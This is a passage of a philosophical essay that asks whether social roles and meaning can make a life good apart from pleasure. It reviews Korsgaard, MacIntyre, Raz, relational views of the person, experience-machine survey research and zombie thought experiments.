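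A hedonist will say that Mara would have felt terrible if she had stayed at work, and that the total already includes the guilt. Korsgaard has a decent reply, describing guilt as the way we punish ourselves for failing to do what we already think we ought to do. If so, the guilt depends on Mara's belief that she has a reason to go, and it can't be the whole of that reason. This supports the claim that Mara has a reason that isn't about her feelings, but it doesn't show that acting on it is good for her, as opposed to good for her father or simply right.

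### The Mafioso

In a reply printed in the same book, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen described an idealised Mafioso who believes in strength and honour and sees no point in relieving suffering as such. When he is tempted to spare somebody, he resists by telling himself that he couldn't live with himself if he did. He seems to meet all of Korsgaard's conditions for having an obligation. Cohen added that a law you make for yourself can hardly bind you if you are free to repeal it.

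Korsgaard thinks that the Mafioso really has an obligation, rather than only seeming to himself to have one, because people are bound by the laws they make for themselves until they make new ones. But she also thinks that if he asked himself why strength and honour matter, he would find that they matter only because his humanity does. That would commit him to valuing everyone's humanity, and he would have to leave the Mafia. She says that he can't repeal his law without a reason, since someone who changes his mind with every impulse never made it up in the first place.

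In *Willing the Law*, J. David Velleman (2004) points out that this last answer is too weak by itself. If a person can create reasons by adopting principles, he can adopt a new principle and cite it as his reason for dropping the old one. Velleman finds a better answer elsewhere in Korsgaard's work. Nobody can change his desires and identities on the spot, so the Mafioso has to choose among the ones he already has. But then he has genuine reasons to commit murder. On Velleman's reading, he is irrational to remain the sort of person who has such reasons. Velleman compares him to a husband, invented by Bernard Williams, who has no reason to be nicer to his wife. The husband's mistake, Velleman suggests, is to stay married to someone he treats as a stranger or an enemy.

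Velleman calls this a concession to Kant's critics, because Kant held that the balance of reasons always favours doing the right thing. Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin (2016), in *Deep Reflection*, argues that Korsgaard need not concede anything. He attributes the Mafioso's wrongdoing to inadequate reflection and thinks Velleman has confused his own account of agency with hers.

The Mafioso case is a weaker objection to a theory of well-being than to a theory of morality. We can say both that the Mafioso's life goes well for him and that he is a dreadful man, much as Rawlette says that the torturer's pleasure is as good as anyone else's. But many people will be reluctant to say that he is better off the more fully he lives up to his code. If they are right, endorsing an identity isn't enough to make a life good. Even Korsgaard's own reply relies on the value of humanity, which the Mafioso never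 chose.

### Goods that exist only inside a practice

Other defenders of the meaning view look for the value of a role in the activity itself. The best-known example comes from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). An adult wants to teach chess to a bright seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for each win, and he promises to play so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as the child plays only for candy, he has every reason to cheat if he is unlikely to be caught. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find other reasons in the game, such as its analytical skill and strategic imagination, because a child who plays for these defeats only himself by cheating.

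MacIntyre calls the candy an external good, because there are other ways to get it. The skill and imagination are internal goods. Nobody can have them without playing chess or some very similar game, and people who have never played are poor judges of them. A practice, in his sense, is a complex cooperative activity with internal goods and with standards of excellence that help define it. A beginner has to accept those standards before she is in a position to criticise them.

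A hedonist will suggest that the internal good is simply the pleasure of playing well. That pleasure exists, but it depends on the player's belief that she *has* played well. Suppose the child is proud of a win and learns years later that the adult was holding back, as MacIntyre's adult does. She may well feel that the win was worth less than she thought, even though she enjoyed the afternoon just as much. Her reaction is evidence that she wanted something besides the enjoyment. The hedonist disputes whether getting it would have made her better off.

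In *The Practice of Value*, Joseph Raz (2001) argues that some values exist only if there are, or once were, social practices that sustain them. He calls this the "special social dependence thesis". Friendship is one of his examples. We understand what a friendship is partly by understanding what a good one is like, and some relationships are so bad as friendships that they don't count as friendships at all. If social practices created close friendship, Raz argues, they also created the particular ways in which a friendship can be good. Similarly, it would be odd to think that excellence in conducting operas existed before there were any operas.

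Raz argues that friendship takes more than two people who like each other and are willing to act on it. It also depends on social practice, because society shapes both the emotion and the actions that suit it. To use our own example, when a friend calls in tears, one person drives over immediately and another leaves her alone until she feels better. Either could be acting as a good friend, depending on what their society has taught them friends do for one another.

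Raz distinguishes his thesis from relativism and conventionalism. Relativism holds that a thing has value only in societies that value it. For Raz, a practice is necessary for a value to exist but not sufficient. The practices that gave us friendship also gave us betrayal, and we have to work out by argument which of the things a society prizes are really good. A value can also outlast the practice that gave rise to it, as the excellence of Greek tragedy has. Conventionalism holds that things are valuable because people value them. This is partly true of birthday flowers, which make a suitable present because others think they do. But nobody thinks lilies are beautiful because other people like them, and friendship is not made valuable that way either.

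Raz exempts several kinds of value from his thesis, including the pleasure of pure sensation and the beauty of sunsets. So he agrees with hedonists that some pleasures would be good in any society or none. But he calls these pleasures momentary, and he thinks they become important in a life only when they are part of something cultural. The taste of cake, for example, matters more at a daughter's birthday party. He says that being a teacher or a doctor can help give a life meaning, but merely not being a murderer cannot.

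Hedonists can accept much of this. If opera exists only because of social practices, so does the pleasure of listening to it, and practices could matter only because they give us many of our best pleasures. Raz's account of how we evaluate things is harder for hedonists to accommodate. We usually ask whether something is a good example of its kind, such as a good party, lecture or father, before we conclude that it is good. The standards for a good friend include loyalty and frankness, and a frank friend can be unpleasant company. So something that makes a friendship less pleasant may also make it a better friendship. But Raz himself distinguishes the goodness of such things from the well-being of the people who enjoy them, and we still need a reason to think that a good friendship is in itself good for the friends.

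Mara's role raises another difficulty for MacIntyre. Caregiving has its own standards and skills, such as lifting a man without hurting him and knowing when to let him struggle with his own buttons. But unlike chess, which people play for its own sake, caregiving exists for the person who needs care. Some of MacIntyre's critics argue that such practices have to be judged by the purpose they serve, and that he puts too much weight on the goods within them. If Mara became very skilled but her father got no benefit, it would be strange to say that her caregiving had gone well. Her good as a caregiver seems to depend on his good, which she can help bring about but can't decide for herself.

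### Whether a life needs to be a story

A person usually takes part in several practices, which can make incompatible demands. Mara's old job had its own standards, and she was good at it. MacIntyre answers that a life has the unity of a story. We understand what people do by placing it in a narrative that began before they were born, in which they are already somebody's child and neighbour. Asking what is good for Mara means asking how she can best live out that story and complete it. On this view, leaving the job can be part of a longer story that began with her father looking after her, rather than a career cut short.

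The philosopher Galen Strawson rejects nearly all of this. In "Against Narrativity" (2004), he separates the claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories from the claim that they ought to, and argues that both are false. Some people, whom he calls Diachronics, feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. Others, whom he calls Episodics, have little or no such feeling, and Strawson counts himself among them. Episodics remember their pasts, but they don't feel that those events happened to the self they are now. He sees no reason why they should be worse friends or live worse lives. He also thinks telling one's life as a story can do harm, because people tend to improve the story each time they tell it.

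MacIntyre's defenders can reply that a life may have the shape of a story even if the person living it never thinks of it that way. An Episodic man's visit to an old friend in prison, for example, makes sense only given their past. That seems right, but it weakens the thesis considerably. Nearly every life is a story in this sense, including the Mafioso's, so being a story can't be what makes a life good. If the claim is instead that a well-shaped story makes a life better, Strawson's objection applies again, since he and many others seem to do well enough without caring about the shape.

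The meaning view does not require people to have a sense of their lives as a whole. If Mara has no such sense, and looks after her father simply because he is her father, her role still has whatever value Raz or Korsgaard can show it has.

### Persons made up of relationships

The accounts so far begin with an individual who takes on roles or finds herself in them, whereas Confucian role ethics, which the American scholars Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont developed from early Chinese texts, begins with the roles. Rosemont says that he is the sum of the roles he lives in relation to particular people, rather than someone who plays them as an actor might. On this view, if we took away everything that makes Mara a daughter, a colleague and a friend, no more basic Mara would remain for whom things could be good or bad. Family roles come first, and Ames and Rosemont think people learn to treat anyone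 well by first learning to be good sons and daughters. They translate the virtue of *xiao* as "family reverence", where others use "filial piety". Many scholars instead read Confucius as a virtue ethicist, for whom good character matters more than the roles in which people show it.

Several African philosophers have reached similar conclusions from different sources. The Kenyan scholar John Mbiti summed up one widespread outlook in 1969 with the phrase "I am, because we are". The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti went further, arguing that a human being becomes a person by degrees, as she takes on obligations in a community, and may fail to become one. Kwame Gyekye, from Ghana, thought Menkiti had gone too far. He argued that people are social by nature but can also judge for themselves and reject what their community expects. Thaddeus Metz, who draws on southern African ideas of *ubuntu*,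 turns the outlook into a moral theory on which we ought to honour relationships where people share a way of life and care about one another's good.

These accounts partly close the gap that the others leave. We usually assume that how Mara's father is doing can affect her well-being without being part of it. That assumption looks much less secure if she partly consists of her relationship with him, because what damages the relationship then damages her.

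But the conclusion needs another premise, that what is good for a thing depends on what the thing is made of. Even with that premise, it doesn't follow that every relationship that makes up a person is good for her. A man might owe much of his character to a feud with his brother and hardly know who he was without it, but that is a poor reason to keep the feud going. Metz avoids this difficulty by requiring care as well as closeness, and Ames and Rosemont avoid it by saying that there are better and worse ways to live a role. On both views, part of the value comes from a standard the relationship has to meet.

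### Whether assigning meaning is enough

Lukas Gloor, who rejects moral realism, has built a framework of "life goals" that comes closest to the view that a person can make a role valuable just by deciding that it is what her life is for. A life goal is something a person wants for its own sake and pursues strategically in every part of life, looking for better ways to achieve it and guarding against losing interest. A doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives at the hospital, but gives it no thought when planning her career or deciding what to do with her money, has only a life plan. Life goals can be roles. Someone whose goal is to be a good parent tries to act, day by day, in ways that an imagined judge of good parents would approve of, rather than trying to maximise a score.

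Gloor thinks we choose such goals much as we choose between a weekend of skiing and a weekend at home. We picture each future and adjust how we describe it until one choice feels like our own. As we come to favour skiing, we start calling the weekend at home "lazy and boring" instead of "warm and cosy". He thinks there is no correct answer beyond what appeals to us by our own standards. So Mara may have decided that her father matters this much rather than discovered it.

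However, the framework is not a theory of well-being, as Gloor acknowledges. He notes that helping an animal activist achieve her goal may not make her happier or better off, since she may care more about animals than about herself. He thinks a person's preferences may be a poor guide to what benefits her. In Mara's case, her life goal determines what matters to her but leaves open whether her life goes better for her, as a hedonist would want.

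Ruth Chang gives the will a more limited power. In "Commitments, Reasons, and the Will" (2013), she argues that people can create reasons for themselves by committing to something. She distinguishes these from given reasons, which come from facts about the options. Given reasons sometimes don't settle a choice. Two careers, for example, may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, since a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't decide the matter. A person who then commits to one of them gives herself a new reason to pursue it. If going home and staying at work were on a par for Mara, her commitment could give her most reason to go.

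An obvious objection is that this makes reasons too easy to create. John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and it seems he too might commit himself to his hobby. Chang can reply that a commitment adds weight only when the given reasons have failed to settle the choice, and in his case they probably favour doing something else. That is a good reply, but it means that an option needs strong given reasons in its favour before a commitment can help.

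The meaning view seems to face a dilemma. If Mara's role is good because she values it, then counting grass would be just as good for someone who valued that. If she values it because it is already good, then her valuing it doesn't seem to make it any better.

Wolf's account offers a solution, because it requires both a worthwhile project and active engagement with it. Caring for a frail father may be worthwhile whoever does it, but it can't add meaning to Mara's life until she takes it up. Similarly, Raz says that the goodness of a good fruit remains unrealised if nobody enjoys eating it. Mara didn't create the worth of the role, but her engagement realises it. If this realised worth counts towards her well-being, as the meaning view requires, her engagement is part of what makes her life good.

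Wolf then has to say which projects are worthwhile and who decides. She thinks that nobody in particular decides, and that we do best to pool our experience and argue about it. On which projects are worthwhile, a hedonist might say that looking after Mara's father is worthwhile only because it makes *him* feel better, so all value comes from feeling in the end. But if easing his pain can make Mara's life better for her, beyond anything she feels about it, the experience view is false, even if his relief is a feeling.

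Valerie Tiberius, in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), bases the extra condition on the person's own psychology. On her theory, a life goes well to the extent that someone fulfils values that are appropriate for her. The values must suit her emotions and desires, she must be able to endorse them on reflection, and it must be possible to fulfil them together over time. Tiberius therefore doesn't have to say which projects are objectively worthwhile, but she has little to say about beings that have roles and no feelings. Her theory is also less favourable to Mara than Wolf's. If the role keeps leaving Mara drained and resentful, it may be a poor fit for her emotions, even if she says it is who she is.

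### Roles that people adapt to

People can embrace roles that harm them. In a 1973 article, the philosopher Thomas Hill described a deferential wife who buys the clothes her husband likes, moves whenever his job requires it, and forms few wishes of her own. She believes this is a woman's proper role and is proud of how well she fills it. If living up to a valued identity is what makes a life good, her life appears to be very good.

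The objection applies to hedonism as well. Amartya Sen has long used cases like this against measures of happiness, because people who have very little often learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Hill's wife is content, so a hedonist has to say that her life is going well unless her contentment won't last or she would have been happier living differently. Defenders of the meaning view can say at least something more.

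How far the argument can criticise a role depends on the version. Korsgaard allows that some ways of thinking of ourselves are healthier and better for us than others, and that we could rank them by how far they help people to flourish. That would let her criticise the wife's role, but only by a standard of flourishing that the wife's identity doesn't supply. Ames and Rosemont can point to the *Classic of Family Reverence*, an early text that they translated together. In it, a disciple asks whether a son shows family reverence by simply obeying his father. Confucius is appalled, and answers that a son must protest when his father is about to do wrong. So a role can include a duty to object, which helps when a father behaves badly within the role, but much less when the role itself gives one person too little.

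Gloor discusses a woman with agoraphobia, a fear of going out, whose life goal is to spend happy moments close to her house. He suspects that she adopted the goal to cope and doesn't truly want it, but he finds it hard to say exactly what would make an identity "unhealthily limiting". He leans heavily towards respecting people's goals, but has more doubts when someone has never seriously considered the alternatives. Tiberius can give a firmer answer when a role conflicts with a person's emotions, as when the wife keeps suppressing her anger. But if the wife's emotions have adapted as completely as her beliefs, and she no longer feels any anger, she may pass all of Tiberius's tests.

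Wolf and Raz can still say that the role isn't worth having, or that it falls short as a marriage, because they don't rely on the wife's own point of view. But this means they may overrule a woman who has thought hard about her life and disagrees with them. Outsiders have often been confidently wrong about which lives are worth living. In Mara's case, it would help to know whether she has brothers, whether anyone asked them to give up their jobs, and what she would say if one of them offered to take over half the week.

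## Thought experiments that separate feeling from the rest of a life

When Mara left her job, her role and her feelings changed together, so people who disagree about whether she is better off can each cite the change that supports their view. Philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by imagining lives in which only one of the two changes. In the most famous case, a person's experiences get better while her friends and achievements stop being real.

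### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists float you in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you come out to choose your next two years of experiences. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick offered the machine for the rest of your life and removed several reasons to refuse it. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay behind and help. You forget that you ever plugged in, and if you can't think of anything you want, you can choose from a library of suggestions.

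The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* favours the later version of the thought experiment over the 1974 one because it compares two whole lives. When a researcher tested the 1974 version, 9 per cent of the people who refused to plug in gave a reason like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which a hedonist could also give.

Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He thought we want to do certain things, and want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. He also thought we want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank is hardly any kind of person. His last reason was that the machine confines us to a world that people have made.

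Suppose a machine gives Mara the experience of looking after her father, with easier nights and fewer quarrels, while an excellent nurse looks after the real man, who is just as happy as he would have been with her. On the experience view, Mara gains by plugging in. The machine also gives her a feeling of purpose, and inside it she still judges that caring for him is what her life is for. All she lacks is a real connection with her father. If plugging in would be bad for her, that counts against the experience view, but it counts equally against the view that a life is good as long as the person living it assigns it a meaning. It supports only those versions of the meaning view that require the connection to be real.

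It would be too quick to argue that most people value reality and that reality is therefore valuable. Most people value wealth, and someone who doesn't care about wealth isn't making a mistake. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Partly following the premises that Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, set out, we can put it like this:

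1. If only experience counted, people would be better off in the machine.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. So something besides experience makes a life good.

Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in reality, so a refusal to enter the tank doesn't show that anything else is good. But people who refuse are turning down the more pleasant life, so Silverstein has to explain their choice by an unconscious desire for pleasure. In a weaker and more believable version of his idea, people refuse because the thought of climbing into the tank is unpleasant, much as they put off going to the dentist even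 when they know they will be glad afterwards. Nozick told his readers to disregard this distress, but they may not be able to.

For a long time, few philosophers worried about the second premise because people's answers seemed obvious. Dan Weijers, a philosopher at the University of Waikato, found 28 scholars who had written that the machine refutes hedonism or experience views more broadly.

### How people answer, and how the wording changes their answers

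In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014), 84 per cent of 79 students rejected Nozick's original machine. When Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter description, 71 per cent refused. So Nozick was right about what most people would say, at least when they hear the story roughly as he told it.

The reasons people give for refusing the experience machine make their refusals harder to interpret. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had ignored a stipulation, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Weijers attributed another 10 per cent of refusals to overactive imagination, although some of these people had only said that the machine seemed unnatural, and Nozick himself objected to its artificiality. Guido Löhr later put several versions to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. According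 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39 per cent of the people without philosophical training who did, failed to imagine the case as described. Some of the philosophers wrote that they couldn't ignore their husband and son, or that their girlfriend would be sad.

These mistakes account for only part of the result. In Weijers's study, about 66 students refused the machine and 13 accepted it. Without the refusals he considered faulty, about 37 remain, still far more than the 13 acceptances. But a student who gave a respectable reason may also have been swayed by something she didn't mention.

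Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill that would give them pleasurable experiences, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 per cent with the machine to 53 per cent with the pill. A pill is more familiar than a tank, and it leaves a person's perception of the world intact. Mara could take one every morning and still look after her father. The comparison suggests that many of those who refuse the machine object more to losing touch with the world than to artificial pleasure. Still, nearly half refused the pill, perhaps because they think feelings ought to fit the circumstances.

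De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, turned the question round, as the legal scholar Adam Kolber had suggested in 1994. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning and explains that there has been a mix-up. Your whole life so far has been a computer program, and he asks whether you would like him to unplug you. There were about 24 students in each condition. Some students learned that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum security jail, and 87 per cent of them chose to stay in the machine. Others learned that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half of them stayed. A third group heard nothing about the life waiting for them outside. (The Internet Encyclopedia gives 13 per cent as the share who chose reality in the reversed case, but that figure comes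 from the prison version alone.)

The Monaco result is the more interesting one, though it comes from only 24 students. Unplugging would have given them both contact with reality and a great deal of luxury, but half chose to stay plugged in. Neither a love of pleasure nor a love of reality easily explains this. De Brigard attributes it to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. If that is also why people refuse Nozick's machine, the third premise of the argument is false.

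De Brigard's reversal doesn't remove the bias, though, because it makes the machine the status quo. Weijers tried to neutralise the bias by writing a series of scenarios, each changing something about the one before, and measuring the effect of each change.

| Change to the scenario | Rise in the share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Reword Nozick's story to reduce irrelevant distractions | 16 percentage points |
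| Ask about a stranger instead of oneself | 12 percentage points |
| Say that the stranger has already spent half his life in a machine | 12 percentage points |

In the final version, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has been moving back and forth between reality and a machine without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one permanently. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent said that the best thing Boris could do for himself was choose the machine.

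Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that this doesn't help the hedonist much. Someone may think that contact with reality is good in itself but that pleasure counts for more, and so advise Boris to enter the machine because it offers much more pleasure. Nicholas McGinnis, writing for the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, argues similarly that a fine meal in the machine is worth as much as the same meal in reality, minus an "illusion cost". For a person in constant pain, a pleasant illusion may be well worth that cost, but if hedonism were true, the cost would be zero.

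To find out whether it is zero, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, this severely undermines the study. Rowland had anticipated the complaint. People who thought the choice made no difference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most wrote something about reality mattering in itself.

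A subtler problem, which Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem, applies to every comparison between lives that feel equally good, including one that Eden Lin has proposed as the right way to use the machine. Even someone who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose the real life, because there is a small chance that reality is worth something and no chance of losing any pleasure. So Rowland's 90 per cent doesn't show that people value reality enough to give anything up for it. Nozick's original case had the great advantage that people who chose reality were giving something up.

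Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise another doubt about comparing matched lives. We may think a real novelist's life is better than that of a novelist in a tank because it does more good by giving readers pleasure, but the question was only which life is better for the novelist.

### Reality, the status quo or other people

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), presented at a workshop, describes two surveys which suggest that people may be protecting something more specific than reality. In the first, it is 2062 and you get one chance to enter a machine permanently. You have tried one before. Your experiences in it were far more enjyable and varied, although you still seemed to make your own decisions and face difficulties such as grief. Each machine serves one person, so you would never meet anyone real, only "enhanced versions" of your favourite people. The question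 was what would be best for you, ignoring the effects on family, friends and society and assuming that the machine always works. Of 140 American adults, 42 per cent said they should accept.

The second survey changed the story only by adding that your family, your friends and anyone who depends on you have all decided to enter machines of their own, and that you won't have contact with them again whichever option you choose. This time 68 per cent of 101 people said they should accept. A difference that large would very rarely occur by chance.

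These surveys have some advantages over the earlier experiments. The participants weren't all students, Weijers checked that they were paying attention, and he asked what was best for them, whereas Nozick asked what people would choose. In the first survey, 58 per cent still refused the machine, well below 84 per cent. In the second, about two thirds thought reality without anyone they loved in it was worth less than what the machine offered.

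The share of people who choose an option in a survey doesn't measure how much any of them values it, so the surveys don't support Weijers's claim that losing their existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. A small loss of value could change the choices of many people who were nearly undecided.

The addition to the story removes real contact, but it also makes life outside feel worse, because someone who stays there will presumably be lonely, at least for a while. This loneliness is enough for a hedonist to explain the whole shift. And if everyone you trust has already entered a machine, you may come to think entering is sensible. To separate these explanations, one could add that a person who stays outside will soon make new friends and be as happy as before. If the share accepting the machine stayed near 68 per cent, that would suggest people care about the particular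 friends they have lost and not only about how lonely they would feel.

Weijers also looked for the kinds of people who were more likely to enter. In the first survey, people were more likely to enter if they were interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed in the past week, or scored high on a measure of closed-mindedness. People who said they led purposeful and meaningful lives tended to stay out, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. People who said their relationships were supportive and rewarding tended to go in, once Weijers took their other answers into account. Both patterns appeared again in the second survey. The relationship pattern is odd, because if people refuse the machine to protect their relationships, we would expect those with the best relationships to be the most reluctant. But Weijers tested many variables without correcting for the number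 of tests, and he describes the exercise as "fishing", so neither pattern is strong evidence.

Why people refuse matters a good deal to the dispute. If they refuse because they value reality for its own sake, that is a serious problem for the experience view, but it gives the meaning view little direct support, since a hermit who spends his life looking at real rocks is in contact with reality but has no social role.

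If people refuse to switch lives because they dislike change, their refusal supports neither view. But attachment to one's present life may not always be a bias. Suppose one of De Brigard's students stays in the machine because the only mother she has ever known is there. Her preference for the status quo is then a preference for a particular person, and on the meaning view, she has a reason for it. This mother is part of a program, though, so the student may value the history of the relationship as she remembers it, rather than the existence of another person.

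If people refuse the machine to keep their relationships with real people, that is the best evidence for the meaning view, on which being someone's friend or daughter is good. It still wouldn't show that the relationship is good for the person who refuses, since a father may refuse for his children's sake. Weijers told people to ignore such effects, but Löhr's results with philosophers show how hard this is.

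Lukas Gloor's Reunion case comes closer to isolating the relationship. The world's problems are solved, and people are queuing to enter machines designed to give them the most rewarding lives. Two of them once promised each other unending love but were forced to hide in different parts of the world. After searching for a decade, they recently gave up, each believing the other dead. They are now a few kilometres apart, minutes from the front of their queues. You can tell them that they are both alive and nearby, but if you don't, each will be reunited sooner with a virtual copy of the other.

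Neither person in this story is defending the status quo, since both are about to leave it. Nor do they seem to care much about reality in general. If we think they should hear the news, we seem to think it matters whether the person each of them embraces is the one they searched for. But the case is weakened by our usual view that people are entitled to important facts before they make an irreversible choice. A hedonist can share this view, since a practice of telling people such things generally makes their lives better. It would be cleaner to ask which reunion would be better for the couple than to ask whether they should be told.

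Gloor doesn't claim that everyone must answer the same way. In another of his cases, life outside the machine is already excellent, and your loved ones inside it would be computer routines that exist only while you are with them. Preferring the machine can look narcissistic, because you would be valuing people for how they make you feel. Someone who wants to enter can reply that it is more self-absorbed to insist that your existing relationships are special when better ones are available.

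More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Kelly Inglis described a future in which every being that can feel is attached to a machine giving it a constant, heroin-like high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent of participants called this a good future that we should want to achieve. But any participants who imagined the high as dull or disgusting weren't imagining pure pleasure, and answers about everyone's future probably reflect moral beliefs as well as beliefs about well-being. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to status quo bias as a reason people refuse the experience machine, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But Second Life users meet other users there, so if anything they suggest that people can do without ordinary physical surroundings as long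 as they have company.

The minority who accept the machine, 42 per cent in Weijers's first survey, are a problem for some of hedonism's rivals. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that the case doesn't count against desire theories. If well-being consists in getting what you want, people who want to live in the machine are better off there, and most of those who refuse would find that hard to accept. A meaning view that takes people's own valuations as final has the same problem.

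### Lives with a role but no feeling

We can also run the experiment the other way round by imagining a parent who is a zombie, in the philosophers' sense of a being that works exactly like a human but has no experiences. She reads bedtime stories, gets up when her daughter has a nightmare, and saves for years to pay for her education. She says that being a mother is who she is, and her daughter grows up healthy and secure. According to *Meaning suffices*, the claim that roles and meanings can make a life good without any feeling in it, her life may be going very well.

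In *The Value of Consciousness*, Uriah Kriegel offers a choice between entering an experience machine, where your life will feel roughly as it would have felt anyway, and staying outside as a zombie, with no experiences at all, while your public life continues unchanged. He says it would be folly to stay outside. People who refuse Nozick's machine assume they will still have experiences outside it, so their refusal shows at most that experience isn't enough for a good life. It could still be necessary.

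Kriegel also borrows a case from Charles Siewert. A god offers to grant the vast majority of your present desires if you let it turn you into a zombie overnight. Kriegel thinks that accepting would make your life much worse and, in one sense, end it. To illustrate this, he changes the offer so that after a week the god kills you and replaces you with another zombie, grown in a Petri dish. This zombie acts as you would have, and the god keeps granting your old desires one by one. You seem to have no reason to prefer the first offer to the second.

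The comparison makes *Meaning suffices* very hard to believe of a human being. But if becoming a zombie is a kind of death, our horror at the offer may show only that we don't want to die. Bramble and Christopher Belshaw make the same complaint about Nozick's machine, worrying that if it alters your memory enough to make its world convincing, it may leave nobody who is still you. The Internet Encyclopedia answers that we are implicitly meant to assume that you survive in Nozick's story. Kriegel can't answer so easily, because he thinks you don't survive in the sense that matters. His cases show what we would lose by giving up experience, but they are a poor guide to whether a being that never had any could have a good life.

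Shelly Kagan's robots are a better test of that. A scientist from Earth captures a small robot and is about to cut it open to see how it works. Its mother, another robot, runs up and begs the scientist to stop. Neither robot is conscious, but both make plans and have ambitions. Kagan has no doubt that dissecting the child would be wrong. Kriegel replies that one would have to be "seriously confused" to think this harms a collection of metal plates, and he complains that Kagan's description is full of words such as "desperately", which suggest that the mother feels something. The complaint seems fair, and it applies to the zombie parent too, because it is very difficult to picture somebody getting up for a frightened child without picturing what it is like for her.

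The philosopher David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*, who see, hear and think consciously but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion with a positive or negative tone. They may still want to advance science, help others or raise a family. Chalmers thinks that killing one would be monstrous. David DeGrazia reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar case, in which angels without feelings want to do certain things simply because they are right. He doubts that the angels have anything at stake if they don't care emotionally about their aims.

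Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, finds both judgements somewhat compelling. He finds the prospect of becoming a Vulcan chilling, but he finds it hard to rule out that a Vulcan's mental life has some value. He suggests comparing the explanations that able philosophers can offer when they disagree this sharply about a case.

Hedonists can say that pleasant experiences have value because they feel good, and that a Vulcan's experiences lack this value because they don't. It is harder to explain why Vulcans would matter. One could say that any experience has value, but Andrew Lee imagines a world containing one creature whose only experience is of slight brightness, and neither he nor Shepherd thinks this world is better than one with no experience at all. Adding more neutral experiences doesn't seem to help. If Vulcans matter because of their goals and projects instead,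 we need to know what consciousness adds, since zombies have goals and projects too. Jonathan Birch suggests that a Vulcan consciously registers whether its interests are going well. Shepherd asks why conscious registration should matter so much if the interests have no value without it, and zombies can register things in their own way. He concludes that anyone who thinks Vulcans matter should feel some pressure to think zombies do too.

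Some of this may not concern well-being. It may be wrong to kill a Vulcan because she is an agent whose plans deserve respect, and Shepherd's argument about zombies is about moral status, meaning whether a being deserves consideration for its own sake. A Vulcan mother could deserve protection even if nothing is good or bad for her. To test our views about her well-being, we can imagine two Vulcan mothers who are equally safe from harm. One has a child who thrives, the other has a child who cuts off all contact, and each mother knows what has happened. If the first mother's life is going better for her, a role can make a life better without any pleasure in it. If it makes no difference, DeGrazia is probably right that a Vulcan mother has nothing at stake. The case for a difference seems stronger than it does with zombies, because the second mother is aware of her loss and wanted something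 else. But most of us can't imagine that awareness without some pain, so our reaction is hard to trust.

### Whether everything good must enter experience

The experience machine seems to count against the experience requirement, because something the person never finds out about seems to make her life worse. The zombie cases give the requirement's defenders a way to fight back. Willem van der Deijl turned them into an argument for the requirement in 2021, and it goes roughly as follows:

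1. Only beings that can feel can have well-being. Nothing is good or bad for a rock or a zombie.
2. An account of *what* is good for a being should fit with an account of *which* beings things can be good for.
3. If some goods don't have to enter experience, a being without experience could have them.
4. Such a being would then have well-being, which contradicts the first premise.
5. So whatever is good for a being has to enter its experience.

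The argument seriously challenges the meaning view. Suppose Mara's life is better because her father is not an impostor, even though she would never notice the difference. If that fact can benefit her without affecting how anything feels to her, why couldn't the equivalent fact benefit a zombie daughter, who has no experiences at all?

Lin discussed a similar argument in the same year and rejected the third premise. He suggested that some goods may require feeling but also depend on other things. Knowledge might benefit us only if it is of a kind that a being without experience can't have, and the same might be true of getting what we want. A zombie then couldn't benefit from either, but two people who feel exactly alike could still differ in how well off they are.

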